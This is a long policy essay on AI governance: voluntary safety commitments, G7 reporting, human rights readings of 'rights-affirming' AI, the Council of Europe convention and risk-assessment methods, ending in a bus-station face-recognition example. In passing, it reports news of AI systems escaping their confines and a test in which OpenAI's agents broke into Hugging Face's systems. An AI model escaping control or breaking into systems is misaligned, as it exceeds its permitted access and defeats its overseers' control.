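The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test so far of whether companies keep such promises. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would identify and manage severe risks from its models, including the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

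These commitments did better than the Paris Call on two criteria, since they had a deadline (the Paris summit of February 2025) and a deliverable that anyone could read. No official body checked whether they were kept, so researchers and campaigners did.

Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to the evaluation group METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Mistral, which later signed the Paris Call. A rate of 60% is respectable for a voluntary promise, and the companies that published were building most of the leading Western models.

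The contents of the frameworks were weaker. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified the level of capability at which they would pause development.

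A company can score low without having broken a promise, because many of the criteria go beyond what the companies agreed to in Seoul. The graders also belong to SaferAI, a French organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management and later endorsed the Paris Call. Still, the missing pause points matter, because the commitment not to develop an intolerably risky model means little until a company has said what it would find intolerable.

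The studies also graded documents, which companies may not follow. Outsiders rarely see whether a company followed its framework when it had a model ready to sell. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a race, but it means that one careless developer can lead others to weaken their commitments. The absence of Google, Meta and xAI from the Paris Call is therefore more serious than the number of signatories would suggest.

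There is no one to rule on whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments, so disputes can go unresolved. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety testing some weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking the commitments. Google answered that it was honouring its public commitments. It had labelled the first release "experimental", and the commitments don't specify whether an experimental release counts or how soon after a release a company must publish its safety information.

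In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They also agreed to work on shared thresholds for such risks. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called this the start of a phase of "concrete steps", Computer Weekly reported. Two and a half years later, five of the same governments signed a Paris Call that contains no shared threshold. Companies have done more than governments to follow through on their Seoul commitments, though gaps remain.

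An older set of pledges produced a similar pattern. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The researchers broke eight commitments into specific actions and gave credit for each one they could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security that it prefers not to describe, so a zero here means that outsiders cannot tell how well it protects its weights.

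### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 tried to check compliance by asking companies to report on themselves. In October 2023 its members agreed an 11-point voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, Courthouse News reported. The points include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and can't do, sharing information about incidents, and labelling AI-generated content. When it was agreed, the code included no way to check who was following it.

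In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework on behalf of the G7. Organisations answer a long questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analyses the first 20 reports, which came from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Japanese telecoms companies, and from much smaller organisations. Reporting is voluntary and open to any organisation that works on advanced AI, so the 20 reports can't be used to estimate what share of the industry follows the code.

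The OECD described common practices and differences in the reports. It noted, for instance, that tools for marking AI-generated content were still rare outside the largest technology companies. Nobody scored the reports, and the OECD did not audit the answers or rule on whether anyone had complied. Supporters see this as a strength because they believe companies disclose more when they don't fear a grade, and small developers can copy what larger ones do.

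The reports can leave out important information because the questions are about an organisation's procedures. An organisation can answer them well without giving any test results, describing any incidents, or naming any model it held back as too risky. Two companies can both report that they use outside testers, even if one gives the testers a month and the other an afternoon. A government deciding whether to buy a particular system will therefore learn little about it from the reports.

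Developers' procedures can also improve while the harm grows. *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speech by a Norwegian government representative, was mainly concerned with fraud. Losses in Japan from one category of scam that criminals now carry out with AI reached a record in 2025. A report on how developers manage risk can't show whether such losses are falling. Governments would have to compare the companies' answers with figures from police and banks to find out.

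### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as preparation for legislation. They expect companies to try a practice, everyone to learn what it costs, and lawmakers then to require it of the companies that haven't adopted it. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul best support this view. In 2025 the EU included such a framework in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. That September, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

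A promise with no penalty became a legal duty 16 months later in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. The pledge probably helped, since companies that had already published such a document could hardly call it impossible to write. It also matters less that some companies did not sign in Paris if other commitments cover them. Google stayed out of the Paris Call, but it has signed the EU code and has to obey California's law.

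Critics answer that pledges let politicians announce something instead of passing a law. They can point to the "morally binding" accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 to "self-police" their development of AI, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The accord came amid reports of AI systems escaping their confines. The public was pressing strongly for regulation, and the federal government was still responding with pledges three years after the first ones at the White House.

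Canada is a more instructive case because its government intended to legislate. In September 2023 it published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, meant to cover the gap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but the code remained in place. The bill failed because it had many critics and ran out of time, not because of the code. Still, the code gave the government an answer when people asked what rules applied.

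Critics also argue that when a pledge becomes law, the law may go no further than the pledge. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the one he signed a year later largely requires what the leading companies were already doing. Developers still choose their own thresholds. If the frameworks are as thin as Stelling and colleagues found, a legal duty to follow them will make companies keep their word but won't improve safety much.

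This record suggests that pledges give lawmakers tested wording and weaken the claim that a rule is unworkable, but don't create the will to legislate. The EU and California already had that will when the Seoul frameworks appeared, but the US Congress didn't. This is a reason for governments negotiating the next declaration to link its promises to law from the start. For example, the nine governments in Paris could have announced that each would propose mandatory incident reporting at home if the companies had no working arrangement by the end of 2027. That would have given companies that preferred to design their own system a reason to do so quickly.

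## Deciding what "rights-affirming" requires

Biden did not define "rights-affirming" in his 2023 executive order on AI. The order gave nobody a right they could enforce in court against the government, so a judge was unlikely to settle the term's meaning. USAID repeated the phrase from the order in January 2024, when it asked the public for advice on its development playbook.

Earlier statements hint that "rights-affirming" had an ambitious meaning. Seven months before the order, the White House's *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023) said the administration wanted democracies to stand for an "affirmative" and "rights-respecting" view of technology as well as against its abuse. The Summit for Democracy that month also featured "democracy-affirming technologies". Tech Policy Press' *Eight Takeaways on Tech from the Summit for Democracy* called the term a "nebulous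 neologism" for tools that advance some democratic values, so a tool that only avoided harm would not have qualified.

### Three readings of the phrase

On the weakest reading, "rights-affirming" only requires that nobody build or use an AI system in a way that violates human rights. A stronger reading requires due diligence, so the responsible organisations must look for possible harm before and after launch, prevent what they can, track the results and repair the damage. The strongest reading requires promotion, meaning that the system must help people enjoy a right more fully than they otherwise would.

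A development bank might pay for software that decides the order in which a port's cranes unload containers. The software passes the test of not violating rights, because it uses no personal data and makes no decisions about individuals. It fails the promotion test, because moving containers faster doesn't make it easier for anyone to speak, worship, learn or get medical care. Counting indirect benefits would make almost any useful product rights-affirming, and the term would no longer help a buyer choose between products. An economist might, for example, count the port software because cheaper imports raise living standards and an adequate standard of living is a human right.

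A project in northern Brazil has a better claim to be rights-affirming. From 2017 to 2021, USAID supported a system from the organisation Rainforest Connection that detects the sound of chainsaws in the forests of the Tembé people, allowing a quick response to illegal logging. This helps protect land the Tembé depend on. But the system could still violate their privacy if the microphones picked up conversations and someone misused the recordings, so a government that promotes one right should still check whether it is putting others at risk.

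A government can use all three readings for different decisions. It can refuse systems that would violate rights, require due diligence as evidence that a system won't, and favour projects that promote rights when choosing what to fund. The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a guide to assessing systems, fits this approach. It is meant to help organisations respect rights, and it lists "facilitating enjoyment of human rights" among the benefits of AI that respects them.

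### Where the rights come from

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. It is not a treaty, though lawyers regard parts of it as binding customary law. States turned most of it into law through two 1966 treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and fair trials. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education, an adequate standard of living and a share in the benefits of science. Later treaties add detail on racial discrimination, women, children and people with disabilities.

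Each covenant has more than 170 parties, but the two leading AI powers have each ratified only one. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights and only signed the one on economic, social and cultural rights, while China has done the opposite. American and Chinese officials who promise to respect human rights may therefore mean different rights.

A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. A government may limit most of the rights that AI affects, but only if the limit serves a legitimate aim and passes three further tests:

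- **Legality.** A published law must allow the measure and be precise enough for people to foresee when officials may use it.
- **Necessity.** The measure must serve the aim, and no less intrusive measure would do.
- **Proportionality.** The benefit must outweigh the harm to people's rights, including the rights of bystanders.

Judges have applied these tests to face recognition. In 2020 an English appeal court held that police in South Wales had used live face recognition unlawfully, because the rules left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where. The judges found that the effect on the man who sued was proportionate, so the police failed only the legality test. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia, whose police had used the technology to identify a peaceful protester and then arrest him in the Moscow metro. His offence was minor and he had endangered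 nobody, so the court found that using face recognition against him was not necessary in a democratic society.

Economic and social rights, by contrast, require a state to take steps towards them with the resources it has, without discriminating. A poor country doesn't break the law by lacking an AI tutor in every school, but it may if it introduces one that works only in the majority's language.

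Human rights treaties bind states, but most AI comes from companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, cover both. A state has a duty to protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through laws, regulators and courts. A company has a responsibility to respect rights wherever it operates, even if the local government doesn't, and to carry out due diligence. Both have to give victims ways to obtain a remedy. The company's responsibility is a social expectation unless a national law or a contract makes it binding, so a government that wants to rely on it should write it into a law or contract.

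### Duties to people in other countries

A state clearly owes human rights duties to people on its own territory. Whether it also owes them to someone abroad who is harmed by an AI system it exported or funded depends on how closely it was involved.

| What the state does | Does it owe a duty to people abroad? |
|---|---|
| Its own officers use the system on people they detain or control abroad | Yes, according to the UN Human Rights Committee and the International Court of Justice |
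| Its agencies process data about people abroad on computers at home | Probably, in Europe; the European Court of Human Rights accepted this for intercepted communications in 2023 |
| It gives or funds a system, knowing that the recipient will use it for abuses | Yes, under the general rule against knowingly helping another state to break international law, but knowledge is hard to prove |
| It lets a company based there sell the system | Disputed |

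The United States has long rejected even the duty in the top row, at least under the civil and political covenant. It relies on the covenant's wording, which protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, reads this as covering people who meet either condition.

UN texts differ on whether states must regulate private exports. The Guiding Principles do not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, but they allow it. The UN committee on economic and social rights went further in 2017 and told states to prevent abuses abroad by companies based in their territory. A year later, the Human Rights Committee took a similar position on direct and reasonably foreseeable threats to life. Governments often treat these committees' views as advice.

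Under the rule on knowing assistance, an official who never asks how the foreign police will use a camera system is harder to hold responsible than one who asked and went ahead. This is a strong argument for the due diligence reading, which treats failing to ask as a fault in itself.

### The General Assembly resolution of March 2024

The UN General Assembly applied human rights law to AI in a resolution that the United States drafted and more than 120 other states backed, according to UN News (2024). The Assembly's record shows that it adopted the text without a vote on 21 March 2024.

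The strongest passage is paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Member states called on each other to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that is "impossible" to run without breaking international human rights law. They made the same request about systems that create "undue risks" for people's rights, especially the rights of people in vulnerable situations.

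Few systems meet the "impossible" standard, because a supplier can nearly always describe one lawful use. For example, a face recognition system that finds dissidents can also find missing children. "Undue risks" covers more systems, but the Assembly didn't specify who decides when a risk is undue. The drafters counted sale and procurement as stages in a system's life and wanted rights protected at every stage, but the request to stop applies only to use. An exporting government can therefore argue that the request is aimed at its customers. The resolution also excludes military AI and, like other General Assembly resolutions on AI, is not binding.

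The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 still "strongly" commended the passage in its statement *UN*, and noted that the Assembly had addressed companies and other users as well as states. Diplomats can also quote the passage to any government, since none asked for a vote. The State Department quoted it four months later to support its claim that human rights apply everywhere.

Most of the resolution concerns development. In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly promised to close the digital divides between and within countries. It then listed many ways to help poorer states with connectivity, skills, computing and finance. Richer countries protected themselves with the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which means nobody has to hand over technology. The Assembly also encouraged practical safeguards, such as telling people about automated decisions that affect them and letting a human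 review those decisions.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has put similar principles into a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of UN Resolution A/78/L.49* (Grabowska, 2025) groups the convention with the General Assembly resolution and the EU's AI Act as the three key international documents of 2024. Of the three, only the AI Act is binding law so far.

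A state that joins the convention must ensure that its authorities use AI consistently with human rights and without undermining democratic institutions. It must follow principles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. When a system could significantly affect someone's rights, the authorities must document it, give the person enough information to contest a decision, and provide a way to complain. They must also assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with more effort where the likely harm is greater. The Council of Europe has published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for doing this.

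The convention requires states to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but a government can meet that duty by concluding that none do. The U.S. Department of State (2024) welcomed the convention as a "shared baseline" and said the United States had long supported its principles, which suggests that American negotiators didn't think they had conceded much.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must either apply the same principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

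Three parties had done so by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway and the EU will apply the full set of duties to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. A person whose bank uses AI to refuse them a loan could expect the treaty's safeguards to apply in Norway. In a country that chose other measures, they might have only existing consumer law or a voluntary code like Canada's.

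The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. Each government initially decides what counts as national security. If it classifies the monitoring of protests as national security, protesters lose the protection of the convention's rules on records, notice and complaints, and have to rely on older treaties.

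Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems might therefore fall within the convention, if the state responsible had joined.

**Monitoring.** Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done to carry out the treaty. Each party must also have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance. A conference of the parties will discuss how the treaty is working. The treaty creates no court, fines or international complaints procedure for individuals. Someone in a Council of Europe member state can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but only over a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

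**Legal force.** The AI convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. It had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had approved the step by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Albania was the latest to sign, in June. Five signatories are from outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all G7 members as signatories, which is correct only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy.

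According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from its member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. At least four more ratifications are needed, and the EU does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The target is achievable because fifteen of the signatories are member states, but none of them had ratified the convention more than two years after it opened for signature.

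The United States signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, under Biden. Until it ratifies, its only obligation is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The official record shows no American ratification or withdrawal of the signature. Ratification would normally require the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Trump is unlikely to ask for it because he opposes global governance of AI. Officials in other countries can remind their American counterparts of the signature but can't claim that the United States has broken the treaty.

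### The Freedom Online Coalition

Governments that want to defend human rights in AI diplomacy often coordinate through the Freedom Online Coalition, which 15 states founded in The Hague in 2011. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 41 members as of April 2026. Most are European, but they include Argentina, Chile, Ghana, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Mongolia and Tunisia. Switzerland chairs the group this year, and Taiwan is an observer. Members agree on joint positions before UN meetings and issue statements, but joining "does not create new obligations", as the coalition noted when Switzerland became a member.

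The United States, a founder of the Freedom Online Coalition, is no longer on its list of members. On 7 January 2026 the US government announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio described as redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026). The coalition received the formal letter on 10 February and said that it regretted the decision and remained open to working with Washington again (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, argues that the wider withdrawal was part of a deliberate effort to narrow what international institutions deal with, rather than a sudden retreat from technical cooperation.

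The Freedom Online Coalition's statements on AI have become more specific over time. In the *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), the coalition's 32 members at the time recognised that AI could help protect and promote rights. In September 2024 the coalition asked governments, in their own use of AI, to monitor high-risk systems, disclose risks, provide remedies for harm and buy AI securely, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Freedom Online Coalition Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024).

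The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) is the most useful text for a government that sells or finances AI abroad. Its signatories called on all governments and technology companies not to build, use or export AI systems that someone could predictably use to violate human rights. This call fills the gap that the General Assembly left in 2024 and goes further than the settled law on private exports. The signatories also wanted due diligence to include showing that a system can be reversed or switched off if it causes unforeseen harm.

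Only 24 of the coalition's 41 current members signed the statement, as did Taiwan. The United States, then still a member, did not sign, nor did Japan, South Korea, Mongolia, the Maldives or any of the African members. A member can have many reasons for not signing, including slow approval within its own government, but most of the signatories were European or Latin American.

In July 2026 the coalition issued another statement, this time for the UN's Global Dialogue, and members of its civil society and industry advisory network endorsed the statement. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the coalition repeated the earlier warnings about surveillance and censorship and also addressed unequal access to infrastructure and expertise. It called for more investment in developing countries' capacity and support for the African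 Union's AI strategy.

### Individual liberties and the right to development

That addition reflects an old argument about which rights should take priority. In 1986 the General Assembly declared development a human right belonging to both individuals and peoples. The United States cast the only vote against, and eight states abstained. Critics object that when a "people" holds a right, its government usually claims to exercise it, sometimes against citizens who complain. Supporters answer that freedom of expression online is of little use to someone without electricity or an internet connection.

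In Vienna in 1993, states compromised by agreeing that development is a right and helps people enjoy all their other rights, but that a lack of development does not justify curtailing rights. A government that wants AI for growth can cite this agreement, but so can a citizen who objects to the surveillance that comes with it.

Biometric welfare systems raise questions of both development and privacy. A ministry that registers people's fingerprints and irises can deliver food subsidies to families who have no papers. The same system can shut out a labourer whose fingerprints have worn away, and police may later want access to the database. When India's Supreme Court ruled on the biometric identity programme in 2018, it let the government require the ID for welfare but stopped private companies from using the law to demand it. The judges based that result on proportionality, without ranking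 either development or privacy above the other.

### The charge of Western priorities

Critics also argue that human rights language serves Western interests. When the Universal Declaration was adopted, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. The Kenyan-born law professor Makau Mutua argued in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001) that human rights campaigns cast non-Western states as savages and Western ones as rescuers. American policy gave these critics some support, because the United States urged other countries to use rights-affirming AI without ratifying the covenant that matters most to many of them, which covers health, education and living standards.

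The history is more mixed than the charge implies. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the declaration's main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings". The economist Amartya Sen has argued that ideas of freedom and tolerance have deep roots in Asia, and that authoritarian rulers who invoke "Asian values" don't speak for everyone they govern. In 2017, lawyers for the Indian government told the Supreme Court that privacy was an elite concern in a poor country. All nine judges upheld privacy as a fundamental right, and the lead judgment rejected the idea that it was an "elitist construct". Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia were among the first sponsors of the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which includes a paragraph on stopping abusive systems.

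Many critics in the global South want rights law to reach further, particularly to foreign companies. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) describes a joint statement by two networks with 45 and 26 member organisations. The networks accuse a handful of American and Chinese corporations of consolidating "neocolonial structures of development". They call for a binding treaty on transnational corporations and a worldwide halt to the sale and use of AI that seriously endangers human rights, including spyware, social scoring and remote biometric recognition. They also want to apply to AI the principle from climate agreements that all states share responsibility but richer ones carry more of the burden. Rich countries would pay for models and infrastructure that people in the South control.

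Their ban on sales is stricter than anything in the Council of Europe convention, so these groups can hardly be described as opponents of individual liberties. Governments in the South tend to give funding higher priority. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, asked in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for existing promises to be carried out with finance and measurable progress. A donor that offers only a rights checklist does not meet either demand.

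American officials asked for outside views before they wrote the development playbook. One response, *Comments on the AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), came from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation based in Santiago, Chile. In *Response to USAID's Request for Comment on AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), Stanford HAI and the Asia Foundation urged the agency to start from local perspectives and circumstances. For a welfare system, that could mean asking claimants, before anyone signs a contract, whether they are more afraid of losing their payments or of the police seeing their data. Officials could use the answers to decide which safeguards to pay for first, but not to justify violating anyone's rights.

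## Assessing an AI system before it is used abroad

Officials deciding whether to fund, sell or donate an AI system abroad need a way to apply general human rights duties to that decision. The most detailed U.S. procedure for this is the State Department's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights*, which the Biden administration published in July 2024 as non-binding guidance for governments, companies and civil society groups.

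The profile was still on the department's main website on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. It is now in an archive of pages from Biden's term, which the department doesn't update. This suggests that nobody in Washington is keeping the guidance current. It doesn't show that Trump's officials rejected it, because the department archives old pages whenever the administration changes. Officials elsewhere can still use the profile, because its steps don't rely on American law.

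### Risks at each stage of a system's life

The profile includes a table of the ways a system can come to harm people's rights, from the first design to daily use. These are some of its examples:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Designers ignore foreseeable uses beyond the intended one, or build a tool for unlawful surveillance on purpose | Someone uses a system for monitoring vehicles to harass people |
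| Collect and process data | Authorities pass biometric data to other countries, or the data underrepresents some groups | False matches lead to wrongful arrests |
| Build and test the model | Testers miss biased or inaccurate results, or staff act on results without checking them | An asylum seeker suffers from a bad translation |
| Deploy and use | The supplier gives no guidance on acceptable use, or users get round the safeguards | Officials use the system for censorship |
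| Operate and monitor | People have nowhere to report errors or seek a remedy | The same unjust decision happens again |

A government that funds a finished product gets involved at the fourth stage, after the developer has made many of the important choices. It can't rebuild the training data, but it can ask where the data came from, which groups the developer tested the system on, and how the developer treated the workers who labelled the data. If the supplier won't answer, the refusal is evidence about the risk of funding the product.

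### The four functions

The department organised its advice around the four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which are called govern, map, measure and manage.

**Govern** covers the rules and responsibilities an organisation needs before it considers any particular system. The U.S. Department of State recommends a public policy on AI and human rights, a written process for assessing risks, and staff training. An organisation should also check the companies that supply its data and systems, and plan how to retire a system if complaints show that it is doing unacceptable harm.

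**Map** means understanding one system in one place. The system's purpose should be "well-specified and finite". Assessors should talk to the people it could affect, before the design stage and at regular intervals afterwards, and list the harms that could follow from normal use or misuse. They must then show that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the system is better for the task than less risky alternatives, including ones without AI. The organisation then makes a first decision on whether to continue.

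The department took the net-benefit test from the U.S. Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of rules for federal agencies that is no longer in force.

**Measure** means choosing indicators of harm and testing the system against them, before launch and regularly during use. Assessors can describe in words any effects they can't quantify, such as people staying away from a protest because they fear the cameras. Experts who didn't build the system should take part.

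In the **Manage** stage, the organisation acts on what it has found. It should deal first with the most severe and most likely harms, publish errors that affect people's rights, and give those people an office to contact. The remaining risks must not include "undue risks related to human rights".

That last phrase echoes the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI and is just as vague. The department set no limit on errors and gave no example of an undue risk, so two careful officials could follow every step and reach opposite decisions.

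### HUDERIA and other methods

The Council of Europe's method is more recent. The Council's member governments approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the first set of detailed checklists a year later. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the two, but parts were still missing when the Council published it in April, including the resources on consulting people and on dividing up responsibilities. A state that joins the Council's AI convention may use a different method to meet its duties. The Council has opened a HUDERIA academy and an online platform to help users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*.

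HUDERIA has four elements: an analysis of risks in context, consultation, a fuller assessment of impacts, and a plan to reduce harm. The first includes "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy the system at all. Assessors ask whether an existing process would do the job better, whether the data is good enough, how someone might misuse the system, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. The last question is easy to overlook in foreign aid, where a donor may pay for the equipment but not for the people who handle complaints about it.

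The Council also breaks severity down more carefully than the State Department did. Assessors consider how serious a harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, and whether it can be reversed. They estimate its probability separately. For example, a ten-minute stop at a bus station is a minor harm that may affect thousands of people, while a mistaken arrest that ends in deportation may affect only one person but can ruin that person's life. The Council advises assessors to consider both kinds of harm, so that a low average doesn't hide a severe harm to a few people.

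Other differences matter in particular cases:

- HUDERIA lets assessors stop early if a system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights. An official looking at software for port cranes could finish quickly.
- It covers democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights. Assessors ask what happens when several systems operate together, such as face recognition and a database of phone locations.
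- Members of the assessment team consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. A team of officials who all drive to work may know little about bus stations.

HUDERIA's flexibility is also its main weakness. Users may skip the consultation, change the order of the steps, and choose how to combine the risk ratings, so a ministry that wants a favourable result has many ways to get one.

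Practitioners also consider how closely an organisation is connected to a harm and how much influence it has when deciding what it should do about that harm, according to the National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025). This is especially useful for donors and exporters. For example, a government that pays for a station's cameras is more closely connected to a wrongful arrest than one that pays for the station's roof, and it can do more to prevent further wrongful arrests.

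Once its rules for high-risk AI systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect of most of these systems on fundamental rights before first using them.

### Is voluntary advice too weak?

Within a month of the profile's release, cybersecurity specialist Jeffrey Wells (2024) argued in *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile* that the guidance was "mere rhetoric" without enforcement. He expected companies to find human rights standards a burden unless they faced penalties or had something to gain. In *Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI*, Welch and Durbin (2024) called the guidance a "critical first step", but they also pressed the department to consider how to apply it.

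The record so far mostly supports Wells. There seems to be no public case of an American agency refusing or changing a foreign project because of the profile, which had been out for only six months when the administration changed.

Authorities with legal powers have achieved more. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after finding that its system had produced thousands of false matches. In the South Wales face recognition case of 2020, judges found that the police's data protection impact assessment was deficient and that the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. Because the law required an assessment, the judges could review it and find its faults.

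Voluntary assessments can also change a product if the company is willing. In 2019 the consultancy BSR assessed a Google tool for recognising celebrities' faces before its release. Google limited the tool to approved media customers and let celebrities opt out. But companies usually choose to publish assessments that reflect well on them. Nobody appears to have compared the harm done by assessed and unassessed systems, so the case for human rights impact assessments rests on examples like this one and on common sense.

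A donor can solve part of the problem by writing the profile's steps into its contract with the recipient.

### Does the guidance neglect the cost of not using AI?

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours wider use of technology, raised the opposite concern while the State Department was still writing the profile. He argued in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights* that missed opportunities are often the greatest threat. AI can find signs of forced labour in satellite images, for example, and delaying its use leaves people trapped in such work. An assessment that counts only the harm a system does will miss the harm of delaying or not using it.

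The final text partly addresses his point. The department told assessors to weigh the size and likelihood of benefits as well as harms, and even used the detection of forced labour as an example. But assessors must show that the AI system is better than the alternatives, while nobody has to show the reverse.

Whether this is fair depends on who bears the risk. Castro is probably right about a tool that screens for tuberculosis in a district without a doctor, because patients can refuse the test and many would otherwise get no diagnosis. Passengers at a bus station can't refuse a camera, and most gain little from being scanned. Human rights law also requires a government to show that no less intrusive measure would work, so the burden is fair for a system like that.

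### A worked case: face recognition at bus stations

Suppose a foreign interior ministry asks for money to install face recognition at its main bus stations. The cameras would scan 200,000 faces a day, 50 of which would belong to people on the police watchlist of wanted people. All figures in this example are invented.

Under **govern**, the donor first settles who is responsible. It asks the ministry to name the official who will answer for the system, publish its policy, and let outsiders test the product. It also asks how the ministry will train its officers, because police can mistake a possible match for proof. In November 2026 the British police inspectorate found that some investigators who compared suspects' images with stored photos didn't know that a match is a lead to check, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks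 Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on a report in The Guardian. Some had searched with blurred images or images showing several faces, and police had kept custody photos they should have deleted. Police in the American city of Jacksonville made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient grounds, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026).

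Under **map**, the donor asks what the system is for. "Fighting crime" is too broad, because it would justify putting almost anyone on the list. "Finding people whom a court has ordered police to arrest for violent crimes" is specific enough to check. The donor also asks how many of the 50 the police would find anyway. If ordinary patrols catch ten, a system that detects 45 adds 35. If the donor refuses, those 35 people would pass through the station unnoticed.

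The donor then talks to passengers, bus drivers and local lawyers without ministry officials present. Members of a minority that has been in conflict with the police may know about undocumented misuse.

Under **measure**, the donor tests how often the system is right. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert when the score reaches a set threshold. At the threshold the ministry proposes, it detects 90% of wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. With 50 wanted people among 200,000 faces, it raises 45 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. Even with that low error rate, only 18% of alerts are correct.

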